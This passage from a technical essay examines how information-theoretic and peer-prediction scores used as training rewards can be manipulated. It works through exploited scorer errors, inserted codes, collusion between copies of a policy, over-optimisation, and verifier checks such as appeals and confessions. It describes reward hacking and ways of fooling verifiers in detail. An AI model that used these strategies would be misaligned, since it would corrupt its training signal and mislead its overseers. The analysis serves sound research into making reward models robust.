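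Even a small gain in score can matter in training, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. If the other answers in the group all score the same, GRPO reinforces a gain of 0.04 as strongly as a gain of 4.

The bound is tighter for total variation. The same-source score never exceeds the true information on average, so the first step needs no ε. A manipulation can then gain at most the amount by which the model underestimates the information in honest reports. A developer would only have to measure the error on honest text, which is far easier than measuring it on every possible manipulation.

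That error may be large. Two honest summaries of one news story share so many details that a perfect reader could nearly always distinguish them from summaries of different stories. Their true total-variation information is therefore close to 1. If the scoring model rates them at 0.70, manipulation could raise the score by up to 0.30.

### Average error and worst error

For scores without this one-sided property, the 2ε bound requires a small error on every manipulated text, so a small average error on ordinary text is not enough. Xu and colleagues call this requirement a strong condition because manipulated reports may look unlike anything the model handles well.

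Suppose a scoring model is exact except for one unusual format, whose score it overestimates by 0.3. If 1% of the policy's answers use that format, the average error is 0.003. A developer then trains the policy against this score, with the usual penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its starting point. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the answers are equally informative and β is 0.05, the unusual format becomes about 403 times as likely relative to the others. Its share rises from 1% to 80%, and the average error rises to 0.24, about 80 times its value before training.

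With β at 0.1, the share would rise only to 17%. But a stronger penalty also holds back real improvement, because an answer that deserves an extra 0.3 gets the same boost as one that receives it by mistake.

Real training may stop short of this optimum, and it cannot reinforce a format that the policy never produces. But it can still find weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. Xu and colleagues therefore propose that future tests include an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score. Robertson and Koyejo likewise say that their four edits are not a full adaptive attack.

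The training experiments by Qiu and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues do not fill this gap, because neither group had a policy keep writing new answers for a reward that increased with the estimate.

### What a finite sample can certify

Robertson and Koyejo give a theorem as a reason to expect total variation to resist tampering better than Shannon information does. The theorem extends a result in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) about how much information anyone can certify from N pairs of reports. Certifying an amount means stating a lower bound that holds with high confidence, whatever the distribution of reports.

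The proof constructs an impostor, a distribution with limited information that looks like the real one in a sample:

1. Keep the kN² most common pairs of reports at their real frequencies, where k is a number that sets how reliable the result is.
2. Replace all the rarer pairs with kN² equally likely ones that have the same total probability.
3. Draw N pairs. The rare ones will seldom repeat under either distribution, and if none does, the pattern of repeats cannot reveal which distribution produced the sample.
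4. A cautious certifier must therefore allow for the impostor, which has at most 2kN² different pairs and so a limited amount of information.

The resulting ceiling is 1 − 1/(2kN²) for total-variation information and log(2kN²) for Shannon information. If the certifier's claims may be wrong with probability δ, the certified amount stays below the ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/k. With k = 10, the ceilings are:

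| Pairs in the sample | Total variation | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9995 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 0.999995 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999999995 | 21.4 |

Total-variation information never exceeds 1, so its ceiling hardly matters. Shannon information has no fixed maximum, and two long texts may share hundreds of units of it, but certifying even 100 units would take about 10²¹ pairs.

This is a drawback of Shannon information, but it does not prove that total variation resists tampering, because a ceiling is only an upper limit on what can be achieved. With only two pairs, the total-variation ceiling is already 0.9875, though two pairs are too few to certify anything. In the running example, even 100 same-item pairs and 100 different-item pairs give an estimate of 0.125 with a standard error of 0.07, which is too imprecise to rule out zero.

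The theorem also covers only estimators that count how often pairs repeat and ignore the reports' content. In free text almost nothing repeats, and a language model's estimate uses the content and what the model has already learned about language. The adversary in the proof also tries to hide from a careful certifier how little information there is, whereas a manipulative participant tries to make a fallible model overestimate the information.

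GEM avoids the ceiling, but only because it doesn't guarantee a bound on the true information. It subtracts one estimate from another, and McAllester and Stratos show that such a difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They recommend this kind of estimator anyway because it gave realistic estimates in their experiments, which is reasonable when nobody is trying to influence the result.

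Robertson and Koyejo's own tampering results only partly follow the order they predicted. The table shows the effects of their four edits on the Reddit summaries:

| Method | Average change in score | Average fall in effect size | AUC before | Lowest AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon estimate, as in GEM | +0.209 | 2.05 | 0.689 | 0.552 |
| GPPM | +0.316 | 0.19 | 0.638 | 0.562 |
| TVD-MI | +0.072 | 1.48 | 0.772 | 0.707 |
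| Judge with source | −0.128 | 0.77 | 0.655 | 0.536 |

TVD-MI kept the highest AUC but lost more effect size than GPPM, which also uses logarithms and has no upper limit, though the changes in score are on different scales. The judge starts well above chance here, and higher than the 0.541 it got from single comparisons, because a revised version of the paper averages each report's verdicts over all its comparisons. Its fall to 0.536 is therefore a clearer sign of weakness than the earlier figures.

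Some of the rises in score may not be errors. Two of the edits inserted short codes computed from the context. If a code depends on the source text, all reports on that source carry the same code, so they do share more information. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that the upper bound on TVD-MI limits how far a score can rise but does not stop manipulation from changing the ranking.

### An equilibrium may not be where training ends

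Even with exact payments, learning may not lead participants to the honest equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two participants who learn from experience over a long series of tasks, each with two possible answers, "high" and "low". Each participant can report honestly, swap the labels, always write "high" or always write "low".

They first show that it is not enough for both participants to have no regret, meaning that in the long run no single strategy would have earned noticeably more on average against the same peer reports. For any payment rule that looks back over a fixed number of tasks, some no-regret learners ignore their signals. In the proof, the two learners settle on a sequence of reports before the tasks begin.

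The result is better for learners who choose strategies by what each strategy would have earned so far. Feng, Yu and Chen pay them by a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 rule that deducts a point when a report matches the peer's previous report. Always writing "high" gains a point when the peer switches to "high" and loses it when the peer switches back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. In the running example, honesty with an honest peer earns about 125 points over 1,000 tasks. Once honesty is clearly ahead for both participants, each makes honesty more profitable for the other.

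Under the theorem, such learners eventually either both report honestly or both swap labels, so starting with a mostly honest policy helps here too.

The convergence theorem requires stronger assumptions than the equilibrium result. Agreement on each answer must be more common than either kind of disagreement. When 90% of items are good, two honest participants both say "low" on 8.5% of items, while each kind of disagreement occurs on 16.5%. The theorem then does not apply, although honesty is still an equilibrium.

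Sergey Alexeev also found a problem in the version presented at the NeurIPS 2022 conference. The revised theorem adds the requirement that learners stop experimenting quickly enough as their preferred strategy's lead grows. The simulations offer little support for the theorem because their signals violate the agreement assumption. They also count a pair of learners as having converged when it settles on an uninformative strategy.

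A language model in training differs from these learners in ways that matter. The learners choose among four complete strategies and find out after every task what each would have earned. The model has far more strategies available and gets rewards only for the answers it wrote, and training changes its weights in small steps.

The strategy described earlier, reporting whether an item's serial number is even, earns 0.5 if both participants use it and nothing if only one does. Suppose a policy writes both reports and uses the serial number in a share q of them. A serial-number report then earns 0.5q on average, and an honest one earns 0.125(1 − q). When q is below 20%, honest reports earn more, and training should push the policy back towards honesty. Above 20%, serial-number reports earn more and replace honest ones.

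Honest reporting and reporting serial numbers are both equilibria, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. Sharing weights makes the serial-number equilibrium easier to reach. If one of two separate participants drifts towards serial numbers, its score falls because its peer still reports honestly. Two copies of the same policy drift together, so neither has an honest peer to make the drift lower its score.

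The 20% threshold disappears in free text because a review has room for both an assessment and a serial number. Adding the number does not lower the score when the peer leaves it out and raises the score when the peer includes it, so the practice could spread even if it is rare at first.

Developers also usually stop training long before a policy converges. Stopping early can be a safeguard if quality improves before manipulation begins, as often happens with ordinary reward models.

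### What happens to ordinary reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2023. They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised policies against a small model, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

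They measured the distance d that a policy had moved as the square root of its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting policy. When they simply picked the best-scoring of many answers, the large model's score followed

d × (α − β × d)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly exploitation cancels it. This β is unrelated to the drift penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the first curve peaks at a distance of 2.5 and returns to zero at 5. Larger reward models and more training data improved the curves. A drift penalty worked much like stopping early, because it limited how far the policy moved but did not make that movement more useful.

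In practice, a developer needs a trusted measure of quality to know when to stop optimising, because α and β depend on the reward model. The problem persists with newer models, as Liu, Yu and colleagues showed in 2026 with policies they trained using non-reasoning judges.

More recent methods look for signs of over-optimisation without a trusted measure. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses mutual information to make the reward model keep details that predict human preferences and discard the rest. Answers that exploited the reward lay far from normal answers in the model's internal representation, so a developer could watch for such outliers during training. But GPT-4 labelled which answers counted as exploitation, so the finding may not extend to exploits that GPT-4 would miss. If a developer also penalised outliers, training would favour exploits that look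 normal.

*IR³* (2026) compares a model's answers from before and after training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. In the earlier example, with β at 0.05, the unusual format became 403 times as likely relative to other answers. Multiplying β by the natural logarithm of 403 gives 0.3, the size of the error. The method then breaks the reconstructed reward into interpretable features and identifies those most responsible for known exploits, so that developers can correct them. This is useful for an audit, but someone has to recognise the bad behaviour first.

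### Training the scorer as well

A more direct response is to train the reward model against the policy. The policy searches for answers that score too highly, the developer labels them, and the reward model learns from the labels before the next round. If both models improve at a similar rate, the policy may never get far ahead of the reward model.

For a judge that gives verdicts, the main constraint is the supply of correct labels. The judge can reward every answer the policy writes, as long as the developer can pay to run it. But correct labels have to come from people or some other trusted check, and the hardest questions may have none. On those questions, the policy could end up writing wrong answers that look right, with the judge approving them.

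Scoring models have an advantage here because a model that answers the same-source question can train on the policy's latest reports without quality labels. Better answers to that question would reduce how much honest reports are underestimated, which would also reduce the maximum gain from manipulation.

However, this training would also make the model better at recognising serial numbers and inserted codes. Even an estimate that exactly matched the true shared information would reward them.

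### Building an institution around the score

If no single score can withstand enough optimisation, a developer could add checks that resemble a legal system. The policy could appeal when a task was impossible or a verifier was broken, provided it attached evidence that someone could check. After finishing a task, it could earn a separate reward for confessing any trick it had used. The verifier would keep a record of earlier tricks, and a second verifier with more resources would settle disagreements and audit a random sample of the other cases.

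The case for appeals is fairly strong. If a task is impossible, a policy can earn a reward only by cheating, so punishing detected cheating mostly teaches it to cheat less visibly. An appeal gives the policy a legitimate alternative and helps the developer find faulty tasks.

In one version of this idea, the policy forecasts whether each appeal will succeed and is rewarded for the forecast under a proper scoring rule. That would make the forecasts honest, but it could also encourage pointless appeals. Under a quadratic rule, a policy that files a hopeless appeal and forecasts a 0% chance of success gets a perfect score, while one that files a reasonable appeal and forecasts a 50% chance gets a worse score. The developer would need to penalise failed appeals, or reward forecasts in a way that gives no credit for predicting the obvious.

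Confessions would need the same care. If the reward for confessing also reinforced the actions that came before it, the policy could learn to cheat in order to have something to confess, so the developer would have to keep the two training signals separate.

These checks would probably make cheating harder, since a policy would have to get past several partly independent systems instead of one. But they would still require a trusted judgement somewhere. If the second verifier is a language model, the policy can learn to fool it too. The random audits, like the spot checks of peer reports, are only as reliable as whoever carries them out.
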